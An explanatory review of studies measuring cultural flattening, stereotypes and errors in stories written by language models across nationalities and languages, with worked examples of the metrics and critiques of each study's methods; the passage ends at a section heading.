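If one word is picked at random from all the stories, p(w) is the chance that it is the word w, p(c) is the chance that it comes from a story for nationality c, and p(w, c) is the chance of both. If the word is equally common in that nationality's stories and elsewhere, the fraction inside the first logarithm is 1 and the score is 0. The score is positive if the word is more common in that nationality's stories and negative if it is less common. Dividing by −ln p(w, c) keeps the score between −1 and 1 and stops very rare words from dominating the list.

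In an invented example, a story for a Kenyan child reads, "Wanjiru found a purse beside the mango tree. She ran to the market and gave it back." The version for a Norwegian child reads, "Ingrid found a purse beside the pine tree. She ran to the harbour and gave it back." Both belong to a hypothetical collection of stories for ten nationalities, with 1,000 words for each nationality. The table shows the scores of three words for Kenya.

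| Word | Uses in Kenyan stories | Uses in all stories | NPMI with Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanjiru | 20 | 20 | 0.37 |
| mango | 8 | 20 | 0.19 |
| purse | 2 | 20 | 0 |

For "mango", p(w, c) is 8 ÷ 10,000, p(w) is 20 ÷ 10,000 and p(c) is 0.1. The word is therefore four times as common in Kenyan stories as expected by chance, and the score is ln 4 ÷ −ln 0.0008 = 1.39 ÷ 7.13 = 0.19.

To decide how many of the top-scoring words count as cultural markers, Bhatt and colleagues trained a classifier, a smaller language model, to identify the nationality in the prompt from the story. They then replaced the top 1% of each nationality's words with a blank, then the top 2%, and so on, until the classifier did no better than guessing. In the example, blanking three words in each version is enough, because both stories then read, "X found a purse beside the X tree. She ran to the X and gave it back."

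On GPT-4o mini's original stories, the classifier scored 0.968 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.005. Its score fell to the level of random guessing once the researchers masked the top 11% of the vocabulary. The share of vocabulary they had to mask was also 11% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 9% for Gemma and the larger Llama, and 17% for the smaller Llama. Masking randomly chosen words lowered the score more slowly.

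Cultural words make up 9% to 17% of the distinct words in the vocabulary, not of each story's text. "The" may make up a twentieth of a story's text, but it counts as only one word in the vocabulary.

The result also depends on the classifier. The researchers trained it on complete stories, in which names reveal the nationality, and then tested it on masked ones. A classifier trained on masked stories might have learned to use subtler clues, and more words would then have had to be masked. In all five models, masked stories for the same nationality were still more alike than masked stories for different ones, so some clues remain.

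### What is left after masking

Stories that a classifier can't tell apart may not be similar, since they could vary without a pattern. Bhatt and colleagues therefore measured how much wording two stories on the same topic share. They listed every sequence of four consecutive words in each story and divided the number of sequences that occur in both by the number that occur in either.

The Kenyan and Norwegian stories about the purse have 14 such sequences each. Before masking they share five, including "found a purse beside", so their similarity is 5 ÷ 23 = 0.22. After masking they share all 14, and the similarity is 1.

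The actual stories are nowhere near as uniform. The table gives the average similarity of two stories on the same topic, as a percentage.

| Model | Different nationalities, original | Different nationalities, masked | Same nationality, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.0% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
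| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.2% | 2.8% | 3.4% |

Masking made stories for different nationalities more alike in every model, by 26% to 67%. A second measure, based on the longest stretch of text two stories share, rose by 12% to 23%.

Stories for different nationalities share few sequences, but two stories for the same nationality share only slightly more. For GPT-4o mini, a Kenyan and a Norwegian story about honesty shared 1.6% of their sequences, while two Kenyan ones shared 2.2%. Changing the nationality therefore adds only a little to the variation the model already produces for a single nationality.

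Bhatt and colleagues also compared their masking with random masking, which lowered the similarity between nationalities by 41% to 57%. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the researchers seem to have drawn one random set of words for each nationality. Random masking did not lower the similarity within a nationality for any of the five models. Blanking "purse" in the Kenyan story and "ran" in the Norwegian one would break four of the five sequences that the two stories share, whatever the plot. If 11% of words are blanked independently on each side, a shared four-word sequence has about a 42% chance of still matching, which alone would lower the similarity by about 58%. The drop for GPT-4o mini was 50%.

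The recurring sentences are more persuasive than the averages. "There lived a young boy named X" appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, where X was Timmy for the United States, Liwei for China and Julien for France. "X became a role model" appeared for 192. For 163 nationalities, the child attended a "school called X Academy" or "X Elementary". In South Korea, the school was named after the hanbok, a traditional dress. Children from 58 countries "loved to play" something, such as hockey in Canada, cricket in India or soccer in Brazil.

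### Reading for plot

Repeated phrases are only indirect evidence of a repeated plot. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) looked for a repeated plot directly. In January 2025 they gave GPT-4o mini the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story" and its equivalents for 235 other countries and territories, collecting 50 stories for each, for a total of 11,800. Rettberg, a scholar of digital narrative, then read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampled many others.

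In most of the American stories, a woman returns from the city to her small hometown, learns that the community is fading or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings, organises an event that brings people together, and decides to stay. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles beginning with "The Last Train". In a Ghanaian story, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the traditions, so the protagonist organises a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. In the typical Norwegian story, a young woman meets a spirit in the forest who warns her that people and nature are out of balance. She often restores the balance by organising the village. Twenty of the 50 Norwegian stories are called "The Whispering Pines".

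These stories are Norwegian mainly in their surface details, and some of those don't fit Norway. Many of the heroines are called Freya, a very rare name in Norway today, and the stories put tall pine forests beside fjords, where they don't usually grow. The plot is also nearly the opposite of the best-known Norwegian folktales, in which the hero, Askeladden, leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and half the kingdom, and never considers going back.

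In *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Rettberg gives a modern example of the kind of story a shared plot could displace. In a children's book that most Norwegians and Danes know, three hungry robbers steal sausages and chocolate from Cardamom Town. The townspeople catch them, treat them kindly and reform them, and the robbers later save the town from a fire. Rettberg connects this plot with the priority Norwegian criminal justice gives to rehabilitation. A story could include many Norwegian place names and still lack this kind of plot and the values it reflects.

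Nationality did affect the conflicts. In one Palestinian story, a girl and her grandmother are harvesting olives when they see soldiers surround a group of young men. Many Palestinian characters "stand firm" or "stand together". The opponents in the Israeli stories are vaguer, such as masked people who attack an artwork about peace, or a company that wants to replace an olive grove with hotels. But characters in both sets tend to respond with festivals, murals and storytelling.

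Rettberg and Wigers did not count how many stories follow the plot. They note exceptions, such as Indian heroines who want to leave the village for an education, although many of these heroines come back. One person did most of the reading, so it is unknown whether another reader would have found the same plot. The plot is also easier to find when a reader describes it more abstractly. For example, "someone solves a community's problem and stays" would fit many stories written by people. Human writers can be just as repetitive. Rettberg and Wigers cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 films by Hallmark, an American producer of sentimental television films, in which 40% of the protagonists return to the small town where they grew up.

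### What the models put in

For *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral in the voice of a parent, for example "I am a Nigerian mother. Write a bedtime story for my daughter." They collected 5,531 stories. Most of the prompts named one of 28 nationalities, and others named an ethnicity or a religion. Each nationality got about 135 stories.

The stories often reduce a country's landscape to a single image. Mountains were the main setting in 99% of the stories for Tajik parents, and forests or other greenery in 92% of those for Brazilian parents. For Egyptian parents, 61% of the stories took place in a desert, although most Egyptians live in the green strip along the Nile. The kind of settlement varied less. Villages were the setting in 82% of the stories for both Nigerian and Japanese parents and in 78% of those for German parents, which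 fits the small towns that Rettberg and Wigers found.

The researchers also calculated how strongly each word's presence correlated with each region, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that the word appears in all of that region's stories and no others. "Carpet" (0.35) and "ancient" (0.28) correlated with the Middle East, and "dragon" (0.22) with Asia. "Wisdom" correlated with developing countries (0.24), and "forest" and "sparkling" with developed ones. Luna, a character's name, was among the words most typical of stories for both North and South American parents.

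Rooein and colleagues conclude that stories for non-Western children put far more emphasis on heritage, tradition and family, but their word lists only partly support this. The highest correlations they report for "heritage" are with Jewish parents (0.48) and African-American parents (0.38). Those prompts named a religion or an ethnicity rather than a nationality, and neither group is clearly non-Western. For nationalities, the conclusion depends on vaguer words such as "wisdom", "land" and "ancient".

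A simple neural network used a story's words to classify the parent's country as developed or developing with 89% accuracy, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. The researchers had removed only words such as "girl" and "child", so much of this accuracy may come from names. Bhatt and colleagues showed that a classifier can quickly fail when such words are masked.

Place matters within the request too. Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024), in *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, varied the town, with prompts such as "Write a story of a family from Nairobi". They drew up to 25 places from each of 190 countries and collected about 200,000 responses from GPT-4 and four open models. (The set includes plain descriptions, because some prompts asked what an ordinary day or a childhood was like there.)

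One of their measures was how distinctive the responses for each place were. They gave each word a rarity score and averaged the scores over all the words in the place's responses, leaving out common words such as "the":

rarity of a word = number of all responses ÷ number of responses that contain the word

Among 10,000 responses, a word that appears in half of them scores 2 and a word that appears in only one scores 10,000, so a single rare word can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. A description of Marino in Italy, which mentions porchetta, saltimbocca and the local wine, scored 1,296. A description of Râchaïya el Ouadi in Lebanon, which mentions flatbread, colourful scarves and strong coffee, scored 24.

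A country's income per person is only weakly correlated with how distinctive its stories are, despite the paper's title. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.28 across the five models, so income accounts for at most 8% of the variation between countries. The widely quoted gap of about 40% between North America and sub-Saharan Africa applies to travel advice, which the researchers tested separately.

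Two other differences were larger. Stories set in North America mentioned about twice as many places by name as those set in sub-Saharan Africa, and the number of place names correlated with income at 0.35 to 0.49. The software that counted the names may account for some of this gap, if it recognises Seattle more reliably than a Malian village. GPT-4, which labelled the emotions, marked hardship in 20% of the North American stories and 47% of the sub-Saharan ones. The correlation between hardship and income ranged from −0.38 to −0.54.

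Life is harder in many of these countries, so a higher figure isn't wrong in itself. But the prompts asked for a gardener, a couple or a shopkeeper and did not mention poverty. A reader who asks for a story about a shopkeeper in Niger will read about hardship much more often than one who asks for a shopkeeper in Canada. The stories weren't bleak, though, since about 99% of them expressed some joy.

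Bhatt and colleagues also reported that their cultural markers for 19 countries were offensive on average. They matched the markers against SeeGULL, a dataset of national stereotypes that language models proposed and people then rated. Three raters scored each stereotype −1 if it was not offensive, 0 if it was neutral, and 1 to 5 if it was offensive. A country's score is the average for its markers that appear in the dataset.

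Very few markers match. The highest share was 1.9%, for Australia in GPT-4o mini's stories. Only 61 countries had any matches. For 42 of them, the matches were neutral or inoffensive on average. The other 19 were mostly in the Global South, especially Africa and West Asia.

The finding therefore rests on a handful of words. In GPT-4o mini's stories, the matches included "violent" for Syria, "beggar" for Bangladesh and "unreliable" for Gambia. The ten highest country averages are all multiples of one third, such as 3.667 and 2.333, which is what a single word scored by three raters would produce. The ten countries with the most offensive scores for GPT-4o mini are all different from the ten for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The method also ignores context, so "violent" raises Syria's score even if the story describes a violent storm. "Beggar" is still a bad word to associate with Bangladeshi children, but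 the number 19 could easily have been different with another model or another list.

### Daughters and sons under 35 country cues

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) shows another feature of the stories that stays the same when the country changes. The researchers asked 16 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for short bedtime stories. Each prompt named a storyteller (such as a mother or an uncle), a listener (a daughter or a son) and one of 35 countries, which appeared in the form "Our family descends from a rich culture in Kenya." After filtering, 62,873 stories remained.

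The researchers used published dictionaries to count words related to agency (action and achievement) and communion (warmth and connection). Stories for sons had 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words than stories for daughters. Both differences were in the same direction for all 35 countries, but their size varied. The difference in agency words was 0.4% for the Philippines and 16% for Iran. The difference in communion words was 13% for Japan and 2% for India.

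Models evidently apply the same tendency in portraying boys and girls across cultures, though its strength varies. The variation doesn't establish that models treat Iranian girls worse than Filipino girls, because the researchers did not test whether individual countries differed significantly from each other, and some combinations of model and country went the other way. Newer models show the tendency too. Of the 15 models with enough usable stories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the largest shift in the balance between the two kinds of words.

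### What word counts miss

Nearly all these results come from counting words, and Muthukumarana and colleagues tested how well such counts match what readers notice. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, one for a daughter and one for a son, and judged which showed more warmth, initiative, ability and emphasis on family. They agreed with each other fairly well. Their judgements correlated with the word counts at 0.67 for warmth, but only 0.25 for initiative, 0.12 for family and 0.04 for ability. With only 50 pairs, the last three correlations can't be distinguished from zero.

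The low figure for family is a reason to be cautious about the claims in *Biased Tales*, because a story can mention many aunts and grandmothers without being about family, and a story about a family quarrel may hardly use the word "family".

Masking has a similar weakness. Suppose a model did write one version of Cardamom Town for Norwegian children, in which the townspeople forgive the robbers, and another for everyone else, in which the robbers go to prison. The two stories could share most of their words. If "forgave" appeared mainly in Norwegian stories, it would get a high NPMI score, and the method would mask it along with Ingrid and the fjord. The method would then treat a real difference in values as a surface marker, and the remaining text would look like a shared template.

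Comparing wording can also understate how similar stories are. Two stories in which a woman comes home and saves the town with a festival may not share a single four-word sequence, and only a reader like Rettberg would notice that their plots are similar. Bhatt and colleagues suggest comparing events, characters and themes instead, which takes more work.

None of these studies ran its measure on children's stories by Kenyan and Norwegian authors, so we can't tell whether 11% of the vocabulary is an unusually small share. Names and places would probably identify many of those stories too.

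All the comparisons between nationalities above used prompts in English. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach of *Biased Tales* to eight languages and 27 nationalities and found that patterns in English did not always hold in the other languages.

### When a shared plot is what the user wants

Some of the sameness may come from the prompts. "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story" gives the model no subject except the nationality. Rettberg and Wigers themselves ask whether their prompt caused the similarity. They had already seen that one word could change the output, because in early tests without "potential" the model often summarised existing novels. A children's story about honesty almost requires a moral, so it isn't surprising that the child so often becomes a role model. And when a parent's prompt mentions the family's "rich culture in Kenya",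 it encourages the model to write about heritage.

Serious users of these tools tend to give more detail and revise the story over several turns. Bhatt and colleagues do not determine how much detail a prompt needs before the model's output departs from its default plot.

Templated localization can also be the right choice. A publisher who wants children in twenty countries to learn the same lesson about honesty needs the plot to stay the same, and familiar names and food make it easier to follow. In several of these studies, the prompt gives the nationality of the parent or the child, not of the characters. A Kenyan mother who asks for a bedtime story may want one about a dragon, and a story full of acacia trees and village elders would serve her worse than one that doesn't mention Kenya. The harm arises when someone wants a story from a culture, gets a generic one with the names changed,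 and can't tell the difference.

The choice of models also limits these findings. Rettberg and Wigers used only GPT-4o mini, and the newest model that Bhatt and colleagues tested was Gemma 3, from 2025. Three of their five models were small even for that year. Size alone may not help, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama needed fewer masked words than the 8-billion one, and Bhagat and colleagues found much the same geographical disparities in larger and smaller models. The four current models kept writing about lighthouse keepers named Elias, which suggests that repetition persists. But those prompts named no country, so whether the latest models give a Norwegian and a Ghanaian different plots remains untested.

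## Searching for stereotypes in several languages

The language of a request affects which stereotypes appear in the story. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected over 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 recent models and searched them for traits that kept occurring together. Every model linked some groups to traits in ways British raters considered harmful. About half of these links appeared in only one or two of a model's ten languages. Asking for a story in a community's own language changes how the community appears, but there is no good evidence that it reliably improves the portrayal.

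### What a fixed list misses

In most tests for stereotypes, researchers list pairs of groups and traits, turn them into questions, and count how often a model picks the stereotyped answer. These tests can find only the stereotypes that the researchers already had in mind. *SHADES* (2025) observes that most of this research has concentrated on English. Translating an American list into Hindi doesn't fix this, because the translated list still tests for American stereotypes.

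One remedy is a broader list of stereotypes, such as *SHADES*, which has over 300 entries. Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute that took part, reports that 50 researchers worked on the list in 16 languages. But a broader list still tests whether a model goes along with a stereotype presented to it, which recent models have learned to avoid. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of this kind, but still produced harmful associations in its stories.

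Le Jeune and colleagues first had the models write stories, then looked for associations in them, and only then asked people which associations were harmful. In the English stories, for instance, they found a link between asexuality and South Asia, which few people compiling a list of stereotypes in advance would have thought to include.

### One association, step by step

Each prompt fixes one attribute of the main character and leaves the model to choose the rest. The 19 attributes, such as age, religion, income and immigration status, have 79 possible values between them. The researchers combined each value with each of 36 situations, from playing chess to robbing a grocery store, to make 2,844 prompts. Native speakers translated the prompts into French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Each of the 23 models answered each prompt once in each language,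 producing 654,120 stories.

An example is the link between being Jewish and working in business, finance or law. One of the prompts asks for a story of about 200 words about a Jewish person having a family dinner, with many details of the character's background, such as education, immigration status and housing. Few people would ask for so much background, so the stories contain more demographic information than ordinary ones.

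Three small language models then read the story and fill in the main character's profile, choosing each value from a fixed list or answering "unknown". The final value is the majority answer, or "unknown" if all three disagree.

The next step is to count. Each model wrote 360 stories about a Jewish character (36 situations in ten languages) and 1,800 about characters from the five other religious categories, including atheist or agnostic. The counts below are invented to match the strength of the published association.

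| Character in the prompt | Business, finance or law | Other fields | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish | 86 (expected: 36) | 274 | 360 |
| Another religious category | 130 (expected: 180) | 1,670 | 1,800 |
| All | 216 | 1,944 | 2,160 |

If religion made no difference, 10% of the Jewish characters would work in these fields, as 10% of all the characters do. That would be 36 people, and the stories have 86. The researchers measure the excess with a ratio called lift:

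lift = share of the group with the trait ÷ share of all characters with the trait

A sixth of the characters are Jewish (360 of 2,160), but they hold two-fifths of the jobs in business, finance and law (86 of 216). Jewish characters are therefore 2.4 times as likely as characters overall to have one of these jobs ((86 ÷ 360) ÷ (216 ÷ 2,160)).

An association has to pass two rounds of tests. The first checks whether religion and profession are related across all combinations of the six religious categories and 11 professional fields. It uses Fisher's exact test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a table this uneven, and also requires the overall relationship to be reasonably strong. The second applies Fisher's test to the individual combination, corrects for the number of combinations tested, and requires a lift of at least 2. In the invented example, 86 is nearly ten standard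 deviations above 36, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

In the last step, the researchers recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom to rate the associations from 1 to 5 on whether they reinforce a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each association, and the researchers call it harmful if the median rating is at least 4. One association was essentially that Jewish characters in the stories work in business, finance or law more often than characters of other religions. It had a median of 4 and an average of 3.9, and most of its raters did not think the pattern was common in real life.

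Nine of the 23 models produced the association, including three Claude and three Qwen models. When the prompt gave the profession and the model chose the religion, 12 models produced it, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Mini.

### What the 23 models had in common

With all ten languages pooled, the tests found 784 associations, and Le Jeune and colleagues classed 118 of them as harmful. Testing each language separately brought the total to 1,580. Harmful associations per model ranged from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models users rate most highly had, if anything, slightly more harmful associations.

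Many of the associations recur across companies. More than a quarter of the harmful ones came from a single model, but about a fifth appeared in at least 12 of the 23 models, and six appeared in all of them. One of the six links non-binary people with the arts. Another links people on low incomes with little schooling, which most raters said was also common in reality. The researchers argue that a pattern can be real and still do harm when stories repeat it at scale. They suspect that shared training text explains the overlap between models, but did not test this.

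In a separate comparison, adding an instruction to the prompt that forbade stereotypical depictions reduced the number of harmful associations from 94 to 81, though the drop could be due to chance after accounting for the number of comparisons. Asking for diverse and inclusive characters left the number at 94.

The lift threshold makes some stereotypes almost impossible to detect. If an attribute has only two values and each accounts for half the stories, lift can't go above 2, even if every character with the trait has the same value. Immigration status is such an attribute, so the low number of harmful associations that start from a prompt about an immigrant (one of 118) isn't evidence that the models portray immigrants fairly.

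### How reliable the labels are

The results depend on how accurately the three models fill in the profiles. The researchers checked the profiles against their own reading of just 30 stories, all in English or French. The profiles agreed with the human reading 86.5% of the time and contradicted it 4.8%. In the remaining cases, the models answered "unknown" where a person could work out the value.

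The two attributes in the example were among those the annotating models identified less accurately. The models gave the wrong professional field in four of the 30 stories and the wrong religion in three. With so few stories, the true error rate for professional field could be from about 4% to 31%. Random mistakes would mostly hide associations between attributes, but systematic mistakes could create false ones, for example if an annotating model assumed that a Jewish character with a briefcase must work in finance. The instructions forbid inferring one attribute from another, but nobody has checked whether the models follow them in Arabic, Hindi or the six other untested languages.

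The harm ratings are also noisy. Raters of the same association typically differed by about a point, and with only eight raters, changing one rating can move the median across the threshold. Some results are hard to defend. The link between living in a city and having no children received an average rating of 4.3, higher than the link between Jews and finance, while the link between children and homelessness received 1.6. The raters saw only a sentence stating each statistical pattern, not the stories themselves, and may have read some of these sentences in ways the researchers did not intend.

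Most of the researchers work for Giskard, a company that sells tests of AI systems and so benefits when tests reveal problems. They have published the stories, the code and the ratings, so anyone can redo the analysis. The company's announcement, Giskard (2026), reports 118 harmful associations out of 1,580, but the 118 belong to the smaller set of 784. This mistake makes the models look better by cutting the harmful share from 15% to 7%.

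### Where models and people disagree about harm

The researchers gave all 23 models the same rating task. The models' average ratings matched the human ones fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But every model also produced associations that it rated as harmful. A model can evidently recognise a stereotype and still write one, as the BBQ score already suggested.

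The models gave the top rating a third as often as people did. On a five-point scale, they rated stereotypes about income, education, religion, age and immigration 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful than people did. They rated stereotypes about gender 0.12 points more harmful, possibly because developers have worked on gender bias for years. But these differences are small, and the human raters all came from one country and were 90% White. Indian or Brazilian raters could have rated the stereotypes differently.

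### What changes with the language

The characters' origins depend largely on the prompt language. The table shows the most common origins across all models, counting only characters whose origin could be identified.

| Prompt language | Most common origin | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | South Asia, 84% | North America, 3% |
| Portuguese | Latin America, 80% | South Asia, 3% |
| Ukrainian | Europe, 78% | Latin America, 4% |
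| Arabic | Middle East, 48% | North Africa, 25% |
| Chinese | East Asia, 47% | North America, 17% |
| English | Latin America, 37% | North America, 33% |
| French | Europe, 31% | North Africa, 24% |

The English figure is surprising because characters with Latino names were scarce in the 2023 stories, except in stories where somebody needed help. In the newer stories Latin Americans are the largest group, but they are often poor immigrants. Among the English stories with a Christian character, 46% of the characters were Latin American, 48% were immigrants and 78% had a low income. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the *StereoTales* prompt invites the model to mention immigration status and its situations include applying for food stamps and going to jail.

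Some stereotypes varied with the language of the story. Stories in English tended to describe Latin American immigrants as less educated, and a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries. Other associations, such as the one between women and administrative jobs, appeared in all ten languages. All 23 models had much the same distribution of harmful associations across languages.

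Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that models amplify bias against the groups that are vulnerable where a language is spoken. To test this more formally, they listed a majority and several minorities for each language before looking at the results. The minorities for French, for example, included sub-Saharan Africans and Jews. They then counted the harmful associations with each group in each model's stories, and compared the count in that language with the model's average in other languages where the group had a different status. They expected majorities to have fewer harmful associations than that average, and minorities to have more.

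| Group tested | Fewer harmful associations | No significant difference | More harmful associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local majorities (14 tests) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Local minorities (26 tests) | 4 | 15 | 7 |

The prediction held for Latin Americans and South Asians in English, sub-Saharan Africans and Jews in French, sub-Saharan Africans in Italian, Middle Easterners in Dutch and Southeast Asians in Chinese. Most of the other minorities showed no significant change. The researchers listed Muslims as a minority in eight of the languages, but harmful associations with Muslims did not rise significantly in any of them. The claim in the study's summary is therefore too broad.

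All seven failed tests for majority groups concern Christians. Models produced more harmful associations with Christians in languages where they are the majority than in languages where they are a minority. These associations were mainly about poor schooling, illiteracy and origin, and had little to do with faith. The English stories help explain this, since the typical Christian in them is a working-class immigrant. Religion is a proxy for class and origin here, and the method can't separate them. Three of the four minority tests that gave the opposite of the expected result, those for Christians in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, reflect the same comparison.

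*StereoTales* also fixes its list of attributes in advance. The list leaves out caste and any ethnic group smaller than a world region, so the tests would not detect it if a model gave every Dalit character in its Hindi stories a demeaning job.

### The morals that models and people draw

Readers in different places may take different lessons from the same story. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) compared the morals that people and models drew from existing plots. Their study doesn't show what models write when asked for a story.

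They took one novel from each of 14 countries with different main languages and used software to translate its Wikipedia plot summary into all 14 languages. For each of the 196 resulting texts, three fluent readers from the matching country or region each wrote a moral, for a total of 588. Seven models did the same task. By default, the prompt asked the model to answer as a native speaker from the readers' country.

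The morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer to a reader's moral than two readers' morals were to each other. But the models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, "justice" appeared in GPT-4o's morals in 12 of the 14 languages. The models also expressed common values such as security and kindness more often than people did, and rarer ones such as power and pleasure less often.

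Wu and Piper describe this as cultural flattening, but their human data support that only weakly. Two people who shared a language wrote morals barely more alike than two people who didn't (similarity scores of 0.43 and 0.42), and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the variety among the human morals therefore came from individuals, not cultures. Each human comparison also involved two different people, while each model was compared with itself, and a single person answering in 14 languages might have been just as repetitive as a model.

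In a separate survey with over 2,100 choices, readers slightly preferred human morals from their own country to those from elsewhere, but they preferred GPT-4o's morals to both. Readers can evidently like a moral that has lost its local character, so their preferences aren't proof of good representation.

### Communities that live across borders

In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) studied nine communities that live on both sides of China's southwestern border, such as the Hani, known as the Akha in Thailand and Myanmar. They put 11 open questions about each community to GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in English and in Chinese, and got 396 answers. They asked for descriptions, such as the history of the Dai people, and not for fiction.

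The researchers looked for answers that described a cross-border community as a minority of one state, which they call identity ossification. In the terms used for stories, this is a kind of erasure, because the answer plays down the community's ties across the border. It occurred in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese ones. GPT-5.1's Chinese answers and DeepSeek's English ones averaged about 29%. Both models did this more often in Chinese than in English, as did three other models they tested.

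A lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause. For every open question, the researchers separately asked a yes-or-no question about the cross-border tie. In one case a model confirmed that the Hani and the Akha share a culture, then denied any connection when it described that culture. Overall, answers scored about the same for their treatment of the border whether the model had got the fact right (8.50 out of 12) or wrong (8.35). However, the yes-or-no answers were unstable, which makes a link between knowledge and score harder to detect. DeepSeek gave the same answer three times in a row to only 72% of the Chinese questions.

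A language model scored the answers, and on a sample of 144 its scores agreed well with those of community members trained in ethnology. Sun and colleagues warn that the Chinese result may depend on their choice of communities. China recognises all nine as official minorities, so Chinese text already has a national label for each. Neither language is the communities' own, so the study can't show what a model would write in Hani or Lahu.

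### Does a community's own language help?

*StereoTales* has some encouraging results for majorities. Harmful associations with South Asians and Hindus were less common in Hindi than in other languages, and those with Latin Americans were less common in Portuguese. But part of the difference in Hindi may arise because 84% of the characters are South Asian, which leaves little room for South Asians to be over-represented among the poor or the illiterate. British raters may also have missed some insults that an Indian reader would recognise.

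For lower-resourced languages, a model may not produce a story in the right language. Ouyang and colleagues collected multilingual bedtime stories from three small open models. At least 95% of the stories in each of seven languages passed an automatic language check, but only 49.3% of the Swahili ones did. Some of the rejected stories may have been proper Swahili, since language identification software often assigns lower confidence to smaller languages. *StereoTales* found that a language's share of the web did not predict the number of harmful associations, but this may not hold for sub-Saharan African or Indigenous languages, because none were among the ten it covered.

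Other studies have compared prompt languages on tasks that don't involve stories, with conflicting results:

- *CulturALL* (2026) tested practical problems set in particular cultures. Models got 44.5% right when the question was in the original language and 36.4% when it was in English.
- *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found the opposite for Arabic, Persian and Turkish. Nearly all of 26 models matched local values less well in these languages than in English, perhaps because they are weaker in them generally.
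- *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) examined how models describe symptoms of depression. The local language brought the descriptions closer to those of local patients in 15 of 30 settings, which is what chance would produce.
- *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) measured how far models' values were from those of Americans and Chinese people. Naming the country in the prompt reduced the distance by 18.7% in English but only 4.9% in Chinese.

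Wu and Piper's results were mixed too. When they put the whole prompt in the reader's language, the morals both models gave were further from the ones people gave. Gemini's answers also varied more between languages, but GPT-4o's varied less.

A user who writes in Hindi or Portuguese can therefore expect more local characters and settings, but not necessarily a more accurate or respectful story. Minorities can be portrayed less favorably in the local language, as sub-Saharan Africans were in French and Italian. TALES also found higher error rates in Indian languages. The most direct test would be to ask members of a small community to compare stories about themselves in their own language and in English, but none of the studies in this section did this.

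## Judgements by readers who know the culture

In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) had residents of 71 places in India read 540 stories that six models had written about those places. The readers marked at least one error in 88% of the stories. That figure includes mistakes in grammar and logic, so it overstates how often the models got the culture wrong. When the researchers turned the errors into quiz questions, the models answered most of them correctly, so missing knowledge explains only part of the problem. Other researchers have read stories closely for patterns that marking individual errors would miss, such as which characters get to make plans.

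### Seven kinds of error

To decide what counts as an error, the researchers first recruited 24 people at an academic institution in India, most of them in their twenties. Nine met in groups of three to discuss stories about their regions, and the other 15 commented on stories individually. GPT-4 wrote all the stories in English, from prompts that named a place and one of four topics: festivals, weddings, childhood or daily life.

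The participants highlighted anything that seemed wrong and explained why. The researchers gave the comments 18 different labels, then merged these into seven categories.

| Category | In the story | The reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Stalls near the Golden Temple, a Sikh holy site in Amritsar, sell chicken tikka | Selling meat there would break religious custom and could upset worshippers |
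| Unlikely scenario | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for a wedding | A whole city wouldn't celebrate one couple |
| Cliché | The smell of filter coffee wakes a man in South India | Many people there prefer tea |
| Oversimplification | A wedding in Kolkata has *rangoli* floor art | The local art has its own name, *alpana* |
| Factual error | A boy rides a camel into the desert at the edge of Jodhpur | There is no desert there |
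| Linguistic inaccuracy | A character calls her aunt *Phuphaji* | The word means an uncle, the husband of a father's sister |
| Logical error | A woman goes to a temple in Kerala and meets the priest, Father Thomas | A priest with that name would work in a church |

The categories overlap. Father Thomas counts as a logical error, but only someone who knows a little about Hinduism and Christianity would notice it. The aunt's title is a mistake about both language and families. Clichés may not be mistakes, since many South Indians do wake up to filter coffee, but the participants complained that the stories kept returning to whatever outsiders associate with a place, and one concluded, "I would say the writer is not from India."

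Many of the comments also suggested a better version, such as *alpana* instead of *rangoli*, and a claim of erasure needs that kind of alternative to support it.

A study in Africa found similar errors, and another kind that isn't on the list. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people from five communities to judge 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. Kikuyu, Luo and Xhosa readers each found *sadza*, a Zimbabwean food, in stories about their own communities, which are in other countries. Another story described *umxhentso*, a Xhosa dance, as a food.

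### Readers from 71 places

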